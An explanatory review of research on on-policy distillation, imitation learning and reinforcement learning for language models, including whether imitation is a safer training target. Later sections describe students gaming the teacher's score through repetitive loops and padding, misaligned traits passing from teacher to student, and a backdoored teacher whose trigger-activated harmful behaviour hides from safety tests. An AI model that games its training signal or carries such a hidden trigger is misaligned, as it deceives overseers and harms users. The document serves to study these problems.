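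They measure compatibility by taking the 16 most likely next tokens under each model at each prefix the student writes, then counting how many appear in both lists. In one experiment, the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the two teachers were 4-billion-parameter models of roughly equal ability. One was the standard chat version of Qwen3-4B. The other, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GRPO, overlapped more with the student at the start, and the student learned more from it. The two teachers' overlap with the student later became equal, but the difference in accuracy remained.

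To test the second condition, Li and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student and compared two teachers. The first was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the same R1 samples as the student. It scored much higher than the student, but the student barely improved when trained with it. The second teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the student after reinforcement learning. It scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter model, but the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it.

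In the clearest experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the previous setup. They made JustRL-1.5B the student and used the model it had been before reinforcement learning as the teacher. The student's accuracy fell back almost exactly to its earlier level. They then replaced the teacher with the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored slightly higher than the student. The student got worse in the same way and ended at about the same level.

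The source of the training data alone cannot explain this result, because the student wrote every prefix itself, received feedback on every token, and still lost the skill, even when the teacher was better at the task. On-policy distillation moves a student towards the teacher's choices, whether or not those choices make the student more accurate. The two DeepSeek models had learned from the same traces and apparently made similar choices when given the student's prefixes. The larger one was more accurate overall, but the student picked up its habits without its accuracy.

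The second condition is hard to apply in advance, though, because Li and colleagues have no separate measure of what a teacher model has learned. They infer that it has learned something new if it has had additional reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues averaged each teacher's scores over whole solutions and found that the failing teacher, the 7-billion-parameter model, distinguished the student's correct solutions from its incorrect ones about as well as JustRL-1.5B did. Given one of each, the 7-billion-parameter model would score the correct solution higher 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B. They suspect that the larger model's token scores pull the student in conflicting directions and largely cancel out, which would fit the small updates, but they haven't tested this directly.

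### Judging text the teacher would never write

DAgger assumes an expert who knows the right action in any state the learner reaches. A teacher model is also a learned policy, trained mostly on sensible text. Far into a student's confused solution, it has to predict what follows text that it would almost never have written. Like a behaviour-cloned student that has made a mistake, it is then working from text unlike its training data. Its probabilities also describe what is likely to come next, which may not be what would correct the solution. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "64" a probability of 0.98 after "112 − 48 =", although the answer to the problem is 54.

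Li and colleagues tested whether a teacher can reach the right answer when it continues from a student's partial solution. They took student solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them at different points, and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's success rate was 37 percentage points above the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 2 points above after 16,000. Many solutions this long had probably already gone badly wrong, so the decline may be more gradual in ordinary ones. But *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the same pattern with different models.

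Long responses can therefore make training worse. When Li and colleagues varied the maximum response length, the student did best with 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With 10,000 or 15,000, accuracy levelled off or declined, and training became unstable late in the run. In the 15,000-token run, the student's predictions became erratic first at the ends of its responses, then closer to the beginning. Length can also grow out of control. In Zhao, Xin and colleagues' experiments, the students' responses kept growing until they reached the limit.

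*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* measured how much each part of a response contributes. A 0.6-billion-parameter student that received scores only for the first 30% of its tokens did about as well as one that received scores for all of them. With scores only for the last 30%, it learned very little. The paper therefore proposes giving each token a weight that falls as disagreement accumulates:

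$$w_t = 1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|A_k|},$$

where A_k is the teacher's score for token k and T is the last token. For the four tokens in the earlier table, with scores of −3.91, −0.41, +0.01 and +0.20, the weights are 1, 0.10, 0.002 and 0. Nearly the whole update falls on the faulty product. With a 4-billion-parameter student, this weighting raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 6.9 points after ten training steps, but by only 1.7 points (from 48.0% to 49.7%) once both runs had converged. It mainly made training faster.

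This finding complicates the compounding-error explanation, which holds that on-policy data are valuable because they show the student how to recover after a mistake. The weighting weakens the training signal for recovery. The small penalty for repeating "112", which reflects the teacher's tendency to go back and check, shrinks from −0.41 to −0.04. If students learn as well or better with the weighting, much of the benefit of on-policy data must come from avoiding early mistakes, at prefixes close to what the teacher might have written.

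The scores for individual tokens can also be unreliable. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the KL between whole responses with separate scores for each token, which Thinking Machines used by setting the discount to zero. Separate scores avoid a lot of noise. If the later scores varied independently by about 1 each, their sum over 10,000 tokens would vary by about 100, and a penalty of −3.91 for a real mistake would be too small to stand out.

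Even with separate scores, one token can dominate an update. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the score is −13.1, more than three times the penalty for the wrong product. Yet the difference may reflect only the teacher's preference for another answer format. Averaging over many rollouts usually limits the effect of such extreme scores. In Li and colleagues' experiments, scoring one randomly sampled token at each position worked about as well as scoring the 4, 16 or 64 most likely ones. Scoring only the most likely token worked worse and made training unstable.

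### Combining both sources

Many recipes train first on teacher data, which can introduce new steps, and then on student data, which show where the student goes wrong. Li and colleagues tested this on the pair of Qwen models with poor overlap, fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses before starting on-policy distillation. This student started distillation with higher overlap, trained more smoothly and finished with higher accuracy than one that had used on-policy distillation alone. It also had more training in total, which may explain part of the improvement.

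Yan and colleagues added a short stage after imitation, similar to the expert corrections for agents. The student writes a response, a program cuts it off at a random point, and the teacher completes it. The student then trains on the completions that pass a quality filter. A small amount of this data raised accuracy somewhat further and made the answers shorter. *CoT-Proxy* uses text the student wrote before training to keep the student close to its original behaviour, applying a KL penalty on that text while the student learns from the closed model's actions.

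Another approach uses expert data during reinforcement learning. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, from 2025, adds the two losses together:

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{RL}} + w\,L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The weight w starts high and falls during training, so the student moves gradually from copying to learning from its own rollouts. The method can also weight each expert token by q(1 − q), where q is the student's probability for that token. This weight is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and about 0.01 when q is 0.01 or 0.99. It protects the student from disruptive updates, but a token with a probability of one in a million gets a weight of about one in a million, so the support problem returns. Such a method has to trade stability against the chance to learn something new.

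Researchers can also adapt the expert data to the student. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) points out that filtering selects among a teacher's solutions but cannot adapt them, and that small models sometimes learn more from short, simple reasoning than from a strong model's long traces. *Mind the Gap* (2025) has the student adapt the solutions itself. If the student can already solve a problem, its own solution becomes the training example. If it can't, it reads the expert's solution and solves the problem again in its own words. If that also fails, it trains on the expert's text. A student that wrote "17 × 6 = 112" might read the correct solution and produce "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, so 17 × 6 = 102". The rewritten solution contains the expert's correction in steps the student would plausibly take, but this works only when the student can follow the expert's solution.

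## What does a reward add once the data are on-policy?

All the methods in the previous section depend on an expert who can already solve the problem. But recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. On the strongest version of the reward explanation, training on a score can therefore lead a model to behaviour that no expert has demonstrated, and the model's own rollouts matter mainly because they provide outputs to score.

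In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this argument for preference training. They ask why online training usually does better than offline methods even though, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments, its reward model usually learns from the same fixed comparisons. Passing the comparisons through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any, and sampling from the policy cannot add any either.

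### Why both routes should reach the same policy

This comparison omits the reference model for simplicity. Offline training uses log π(y|x) as the reward for a response and fits the policy to maximize the likelihood of the recorded preferences. Online training first fits a reward model r in the same way, then optimizes the policy for expected reward plus entropy. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp r(x,y).

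If the reward model can represent log π for every available policy π, and no other functions, then both methods solve the same fitting problem. The best reward model is therefore log π̂, where π̂ is the best offline policy. Substituting log π̂ for r gives π̂ again.

For example, suppose a judge prefers the correct solution to 17 × 6 − 48 over the one ending in 64 in 90% of comparisons. Offline training makes the correct solution nine times as likely as the other. A reward model learns to score the two solutions ln 9, or about 2.20, apart, and reinforcement learning then also makes the correct solution e^2.20, or about nine, times as likely.

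The result holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage if training finds the exact optimum. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result with a reference model. They also study a linear version of SPIN, which trains a model to prefer an expert's response to its own. This version has the same average update as SFT because the model's unfiltered samples cancel out. This equivalence doesn't apply to DAgger or on-policy distillation, where the expert provides new information about the student's prefixes.

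### Testing the other explanations

Swamy and colleagues then compared the two routes on summarization, using Pythia, a family of small open models. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same human comparisons, and the reward model had only one more layer than the policy. Both routes used the DPO loss. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst.

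Online training beat offline training with GPT-4o as the judge, although the theory predicts a tie. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the fraction of comparisons used for training shrank. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

They tested several possible reasons:

| Possible reason for the online advantage | Test | Result |
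|---|---|---|
| More training steps | Give offline DPO a second pass over the data | Online training still did better |
| Extra samples make optimization easier, even if they add no information | Nearly triple the number of prompts in online training | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only comparisons between the SFT model's own summaries | An online round still improved the offline policy |
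| Online training stays closer to the reference model | Use the same penalty in both | The gap remained |

Another possibility is that reward models judge unfamiliar responses better than policies do. Swamy and colleagues found that they judged both unfamiliar and familiar responses better, and Tang and colleagues' separate preference model had also judged familiar ones better. Neither result explains why two nearly identical networks learn so differently from the same data.

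### Simple verifiers, complex generators

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward is a simpler function to learn than the policy. They compare the problem to a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than working out which way to turn in every cell.

A policy trained with DPO has a similarly difficult job, because its score for each token has to account for everything that could follow. For a prefix s and next token a, that score is

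$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ starting with }s,a}\exp r(y).$$

For example, after "17 × 6 =", the policy must estimate how well responses beginning with "112" tend to turn out, while a reward model only has to score the finished response.

If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, as much research suggests, the reward model will become accurate sooner. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons by chance. The equivalence theorem no longer applies because the two methods search different sets of policies. With unlimited comparisons, reinforcement learning's advantage should disappear.

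One piece of evidence is that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy. Swamy and colleagues also tested two cases in which judging should be no easier than writing. In the first, summaries were two words long, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary. A judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training did not improve results in this case, although another pass of offline training helped slightly.

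Neither test is decisive. The data-source explanation also predicts a small gap for two-word summaries, because a policy can't drift far in two words. The ROUGE-L test avoids this problem by using summaries of normal length. But a reward model has no access to the words a human chose for a particular summary, so its labels may have been poor. Online training with poor labels should fail under either explanation. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others.

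Even if they are right, on-policy data remain important in practice. In theory, one could compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the policy, but there are far too many possible responses. Training instead uses samples to turn a simple reward into a complicated policy.

The puzzle also arises only with learned reward models. When a program checks each answer against the correct one, every new attempt brings new information, so it is less surprising that online training helps.

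### Learning from wrong answers

With fresh data and a reliable checker, training can copy only the correct answers or also learn from the wrong ones. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. In RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), the current model writes four answers to each of 1,024 problems, trains on the correct ones with the SFT loss, and repeats. RAFT++ adds PPO's correction for samples that become slightly out of date within a round. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

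| Training | Learns from wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE without uniform groups | Yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's improvement with the Qwen model and 95% with the Llama model. It still depends on a reward, because the checker selects which answers to copy, but explicitly penalizing wrong answers added little. In Chaudhry's experiment too, GRPO's lead over repeatedly copying correct answers may have been due more to fresher data than to learning from wrong answers.

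Training on wrong answers did help later on. RAFT++ at first learned faster than GRPO, which also trains on wrong answers, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of RAFT++ had fallen quickly, so its answers covered fewer approaches. RAFT++ improved when Xiong and colleagues changed the update to keep entropy higher.

The harm in REINFORCE came mostly from problems where every answer was wrong. On these problems, the update makes all four answers less likely without indicating what to write instead. Removing them gave the largest improvement of any change tested. GRPO ignores them automatically. The last row of the table also excludes problems where every answer was correct.

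A wrong answer is more useful if training can locate the mistake. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied this in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, using two 7-billion-parameter models first fine-tuned on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, training on correct solutions sampled from the fine-tuned model was as effective as doubling the amount of data from the larger models. Even with one solution per problem from either source, training on the model's own solutions raised accuracy by over a percentage point more. The model already assigned these solutions a higher probability before fine-tuning, which probably made them easier to learn.

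But adding more of these correct solutions eventually stopped helping and sometimes hurt. A solution can reach the right answer despite a bad step, and a model trained on it learns that step too. When Setlur and colleagues inserted bad steps into solutions that still ended correctly, the model trained on them did worse than the model that had written them.

Pairing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones in DPO did no better than SFT. The researchers then estimated where each wrong solution failed by having the model finish it several times from every step. Suppose the student reaches the correct answer, 54, in 60% of attempts that continue from "17 × 6 =", but in only 5% of those that continue from "17 × 6 = 112". The chance of success drops by 55 percentage points at the faulty product and hardly changes at the subtraction after it, so training should penalize the product. Training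 on wrong solutions cut off at the worst step was as effective as having eight times as much of the original data.

This method turns an outcome reward into the kind of detailed feedback that on-policy distillation gets from a teacher. The comparison with copying correct answers is uneven, though, because finishing every partial solution requires many more rollouts and checks. The samples were only approximately on-policy, since they came from the fine-tuned model before the final training stage.

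### Copying what a reward has found

Thinking Machines varied the training signal while keeping the data on-policy. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. Both models wrote their own training data, but the first learned from a reward and the second from the teacher's token scores.

Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach an AIME 2024 score that on-policy distillation reached in fewer than ten. Thinking Machines puts the overall reduction in steps at 7 to 10 times. The reduction in computation was larger, at 50 to 100 times, because distillation also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches.

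One reason is that the teacher scores every token, while a reward of 0 or 1 provides at most one bit of information per response. Thinking Machines also argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for good strategies and relatively little to learn them. Once the search has succeeded, a student can copy the final strategy without repeating the intermediate attempts.

A second experiment supports this interpretation. The student trained on a single calculus problem for 20 steps, writing 256 responses per step, and roughly matched the teacher's AIME score. One problem can't have taught it much new mathematics, so it probably learned a general way of working that the base model could already carry out.

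This is good evidence that a model can acquire a skill without a reward, even if a reward was necessary to find the skill. But the figures don't include the teacher's training, so distillation would not have been a more efficient way to produce the first such model. The experiment also had no student that copied the teacher's written solutions, so it doesn't show whether on-policy data were necessary for the rapid learning.

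### Can a student surpass its teacher?

The student in that experiment matched its teacher but did not surpass it. We would expect this, because any departure from the teacher increases the loss.

Suppose the student uses 48 = 6 × 8 to rewrite 17 × 6 − 48 as 6 × (17 − 8), which is 6 × 9, or 54. If the student begins this shortcut with probability 0.1 and the teacher with probability 0.001, on-policy distillation gives the shortcut's first token a score of −4.61, which discourages the student from using it. An outcome reward would give the solution full marks and so reinforce the improvement.

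Students sometimes score higher than their teachers, as Lin and colleagues' best small translation model did. A student can do this by being more consistent. If a teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts and makes a different mistake each time it fails, a student that always gives the teacher's most common answer will always be right. But this only makes better use of the teacher's existing abilities. Filtering the teacher's answers for correctness, or adding a reward to the distillation loss as Agarwal and colleagues did for summaries, can take a student further because both add a measure of quality that pure imitation lacks.

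### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

A reward may help a model discover something new, or it may only make the model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers, by giving them many attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

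The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. DAPO's model began with a large lead on AIME 2024 but eventually fell behind.

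A model with many attempts can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest school mathematics problems that each model solved. The base model solved 25, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with sound reasoning. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's success on these problems. They also report that distillation from a stronger teacher, unlike reinforcement learning, increased the range of problems a model could solve.

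Training can improve Pass@1 while reducing Pass@k. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.02. Its average Pass@1 is 6%, but with 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero, Pass@1 rises to 45% and Pass@256 falls to 50%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a falling average can hide new solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

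They blame the losses on training for too long on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so further training on it can't improve Pass@256 much but can make the model's answers less varied. On two difficult benchmarks, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass over the data raised Pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

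When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues found that the same kind of problem harmed training. The two results are compatible because Xiong and colleagues measured average reward per attempt. Making wrong answers less likely leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't tried, which helps more when it has 256 attempts than when it has one.

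A method based on this idea raised Pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The improvement is only three more problems out of 30, and on three other benchmarks the method stayed within half a point of the base model. A model can also fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. If its chance of success were 0.2% per attempt, this would happen 60% of the time.

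Longer training may add more. Liu and colleagues claim in the title of their 2025 paper, *ProRL*, that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that sustained training improved reasoning modestly and answer format much more. But it also examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

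Studies of the models' internals disagree too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training but present at the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model tends to produce but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The two papers examine different features, so both could be right.

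The distinction between a new solution and a more reliable old one may also be less clear than the debate suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of completing its steps. If a solution needs ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it succeeds in about 0.1% of attempts and has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time. It can then solve a problem that it would probably have failed in any realistic test, without having learned a new step.

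The support problem still applies to this kind of progress. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already assigns enough probability to good solutions.

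## Could on-policy imitation replace outcome rewards as a safer target?

An outcome reward reinforces any response that scores well, including ones nobody intended, such as a program that passes its tests by recognizing them. Imitation trains the learner only to resemble the expert, so some researchers consider it safer. If imitation falls behind only because of its data source, training on the learner's own attempts could match the capability that outcome rewards produce, without a search for high scores. On-policy distillation doesn't yet achieve this. Students can exploit the teacher's score too, human experts can't easily replace the teacher, and most of the strongest teachers were themselves trained with outcome rewards.

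### The safety argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the case for imitation in essays on the website Arbital. In *Against mimicry*, he considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it wouldn't, for example, plan to take over the world unless its user would.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a similar view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They reply to six arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. But they defend supervised learning from humans, whereas in on-policy distillation the expert is usually another model and the student learns by raising a score.

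Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent closer to on-policy distillation. At each step, the agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer considers good, even if other moves were more likely to win. The quality of its decisions therefore depends on the weaker of the agent and the overseer. However, Christiano expects it to fail gracefully. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will act carelessly, but it won't pursue a mistaken goal and hide that it is doing so.

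The token score in on-policy distillation has a similar structure. The teacher scores each token the student chooses, given the text so far, and with a discount factor of zero, the student gets no credit for what that token leads to. Thinking Machines recommends the method because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. The argument that it is also safer comes from combining Thinking Machines' results with Christiano's ideas.

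Christiano considers direct imitation seriously flawed, because most learners can't copy their expert exactly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, which the person never takes, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Reverse KL is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0, for a robot that always fails and infinite for one that always succeeds slowly, so by this measure the robot imitates best by failing every time. On-policy data can't fix this, because the problem is the measure itself. Christiano thinks it sensible to go back to maximizing something, such as a rater's score, although he would like to avoid some of the problems this causes.

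### Is the teacher's score "unhackable"?

A model trained for a long time against a reward model tends to exploit the reward model's flaws. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behaviour.

This reasoning works for a student that can match its teacher everywhere. A weaker student is in the same position as the robot and may reach a low KL in some other way. A teacher can also give high probability to poor text, as it did with the repetitive text from Gu and colleagues' students.

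Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mismatch Matters* that students can lower their KL with the teacher by repeating themselves. During distillation on mathematics problems, the share of responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. In one case, the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Each repetition makes the next one easier for the teacher to predict, and after sixteen repetitions, the KL had fallen by a factor of 63. When given the beginning of a student's loop, the teacher continued the loop 93% of the time.

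Suppose the token that starts a loop scores −10 and each of the next 10,000 tokens scores −0.0004, in line with the median KL that Yu and colleagues measured in one loop. The looping response totals −14. A reasonable solution with 1,000 tokens that score −0.05 each totals −50, so the useless looping response scores better.

With a discount of zero, the student gets no credit for starting the loop, but loops can still spread. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that when most scores are negative, training mainly lowers token probabilities by different amounts. Tokens inside a loop have scores close to zero, so training lowers their probabilities least.

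Cui and colleagues compared a successful run with one that collapsed. In the successful run, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from JustRL-1.5B. In the run that collapsed, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from Qwen3-4B. The table gives results on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reached length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
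| DeepSeek student, after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Qwen student, before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Qwen student, after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |

The loss converged smoothly in both runs, so it did not reveal the collapse. But the problem was visible before training when Cui and colleagues ranked each student's responses by the teacher's average score. The JustRL teacher gave its highest scores to shorter responses that were more often correct. The Qwen teacher gave its highest scores to long, repetitive responses that were almost always wrong, although it rarely wrote such text itself. A model that solves problems well can therefore still be a poor judge of a student's attempts.

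Students can exploit an average score in other ways too. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes students that padded bad responses with filler, which spread the penalty over more tokens, and students that stopped early, after a part that scored well. With padding, the average score kept rising while performance fell. In one run from *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu et al., 2026), the teacher gave high probabilities to filler after the student had effectively reached an answer, and later to malformed text.

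Defenders of the method can reply that these failures are easy to notice and often preventable. When Cui and colleagues left out of the loss any responses that reached the length limit, the Qwen student recovered, and its average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student already trained with SFT prevented the collapse and raised accuracy to 16.4%, although this student was stronger to begin with. Yu and colleagues limited the largest penalties and trained the student directly on tokens the teacher preferred. Accuracy rose from 6.9% to 20.2%, and the average response shrank from 22,395 to 7,294 tokens.

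Some repairs weaken the safety argument, though, because they judge the outcome again. Excluding unfinished responses is a mild example. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) goes further and uses an outcome reward to decide which responses the student learns from. It keeps a correct response only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a wrong one only if the teacher assigns it a lower probability.

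Another repair is to keep updating the judge. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a second network as a judge that tells the student's responses from the teacher's, and trains the student to fool it. When the researchers froze the judge, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing far too much. When the judge kept learning alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. So a measure of resemblance can be exploited like any other reward, though this is harder when the judge adapts.

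After extra sampling and manual checks, Cui and colleagues also found no AIME problem that a student could solve only after successful distillation. The training made existing solutions more frequent but didn't appear to create new ones, which suggests that it wouldn't easily create new kinds of bad behaviour either. But Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, so this isn't a clear advantage over outcome rewards.

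### Can people replace the teacher model?

The safety argument is strongest when the expert is human, but a human expert can't give a probability for every token in thousands of responses. Thinking Machines' run on a single calculus problem used 5,120 responses. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 850 hours to mark them.

Robotics researchers have found that people also struggle to label actions while the learner is in control, as DAgger requires. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that people rely on feedback from the vehicle to steer well. If their steering has no effect, or only sometimes takes effect, the controls seem to lag and people may overcorrect. Their labels then don't show how they would normally drive.

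In Kelly and colleagues' version, Human-Gated DAgger, the learner drives until the human sees danger and takes the wheel. The human returns the car to safety and hands back control. Only the human's actions during these recoveries become new training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. Training began with 10,000 labels, each giving the human's action at one moment in an ordinary demonstration. Five further rounds added about 2,000 labels each, for a total of nearly 20,000. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, while Human-Gated DAgger's had no failures of either kind. Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little data from the real car to draw firm conclusions. In simulation, DAgger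 became unstable in later rounds, when the learner controlled the car more often, and they suspect that the human's labels had got worse.

Having experts take over from the learner could make human experts practical for language models too. Lauffer and colleagues' software agents improved with only 961 corrections, although a model wrote the corrections. The learner can also help decide when to ask for help. Kelly and colleagues used several networks as the learner and measured how much the networks disagreed. In simulation, the car had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations where disagreement was above a learned threshold as when it started below that threshold. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) extends this approach by using novelty and risk to decide when to request human help within a limited budget.

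The harder problem is that people may not know what to do in the situations a learner reaches. Kelly and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognize and respond to danger. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that even in familiar situations, an expert may act differently in the same state because people also respond to what happened earlier.

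A driver can see that a car is about to leave the road, but a mathematician may need hours to find the error in a long, unusual proof. If an AI system reasons with concepts its supervisor has never encountered, the supervisor may be unable to judge its plans at all. The blog post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* raises this objection about an AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology. A model that has learned to imitate the supervisor wouldn't understand the plans either.

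Christiano replies that the overseer doesn't have to work alone or in real time. The agent predicts what the overseer would say if given a long time to think, powerful computers and many assistants, and an earlier AI system could help oversee a more capable one. But the agent still has to learn to predict these ratings, and Christiano acknowledges that data on what people approve of are much scarcer than data on what actions lead to. He also warns that an agent that maximizes approval might find actions the overseer rates highly by mistake, a weakness reward models share.

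### What the student inherits

A student that matches its teacher can also acquire traits that nobody meant to pass on. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, have it write unrelated text, such as sequences of numbers, and then fine-tune a student on that text. The student often acquires the trait.

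These data are off-policy, and filtering them doesn't solve the problem. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), students have inherited preferences and even misaligned behaviour from data after every meaningful reference to those traits had been removed. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's if both started from the same model.

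*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) tested whether on-policy distillation avoids this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to respond harmfully on one narrow kind of task, such as medical advice, and used it as the teacher. They then trained the original model as the student, using only harmless prompts. For SFT and off-policy distillation, they removed any teacher responses that seemed misaligned. On-policy distillation used no text from the teacher. The table shows how often each model then gave coherent but misaligned responses.

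| Model | Trained on general prompts | Trained on mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Student after SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Student after off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The original model gave such responses 6.7% of the time and the teacher 83.3%. On-policy data therefore gave little or no protection. The student might have learned to repeat its own rare bad responses, so in another test the researchers removed these before each update, but the trained student was just as misaligned.

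Askin and colleagues' student and teacher started from the same model, which might have made the transfer easier. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that subliminal learning works mainly under this condition. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found on-policy transfer between different models. The students continued ordinary text, without any mention of bears, while a teacher that favoured bears supplied its probabilities for every next token. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the effect came from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even though the text contained none of them. Most of the detailed experiments used very small models, and the traits were harmless.

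Hidden behaviour can pass to the student as well. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a student that learned to behave harmfully when a prompt contained a secret trigger, but refused other harmful requests more often than before. Ordinary safety tests could therefore make a student look safer when it isn't. The result required a sabotaged teacher and prompts that contained the trigger, so it doesn't show that such behaviour arises by accident.

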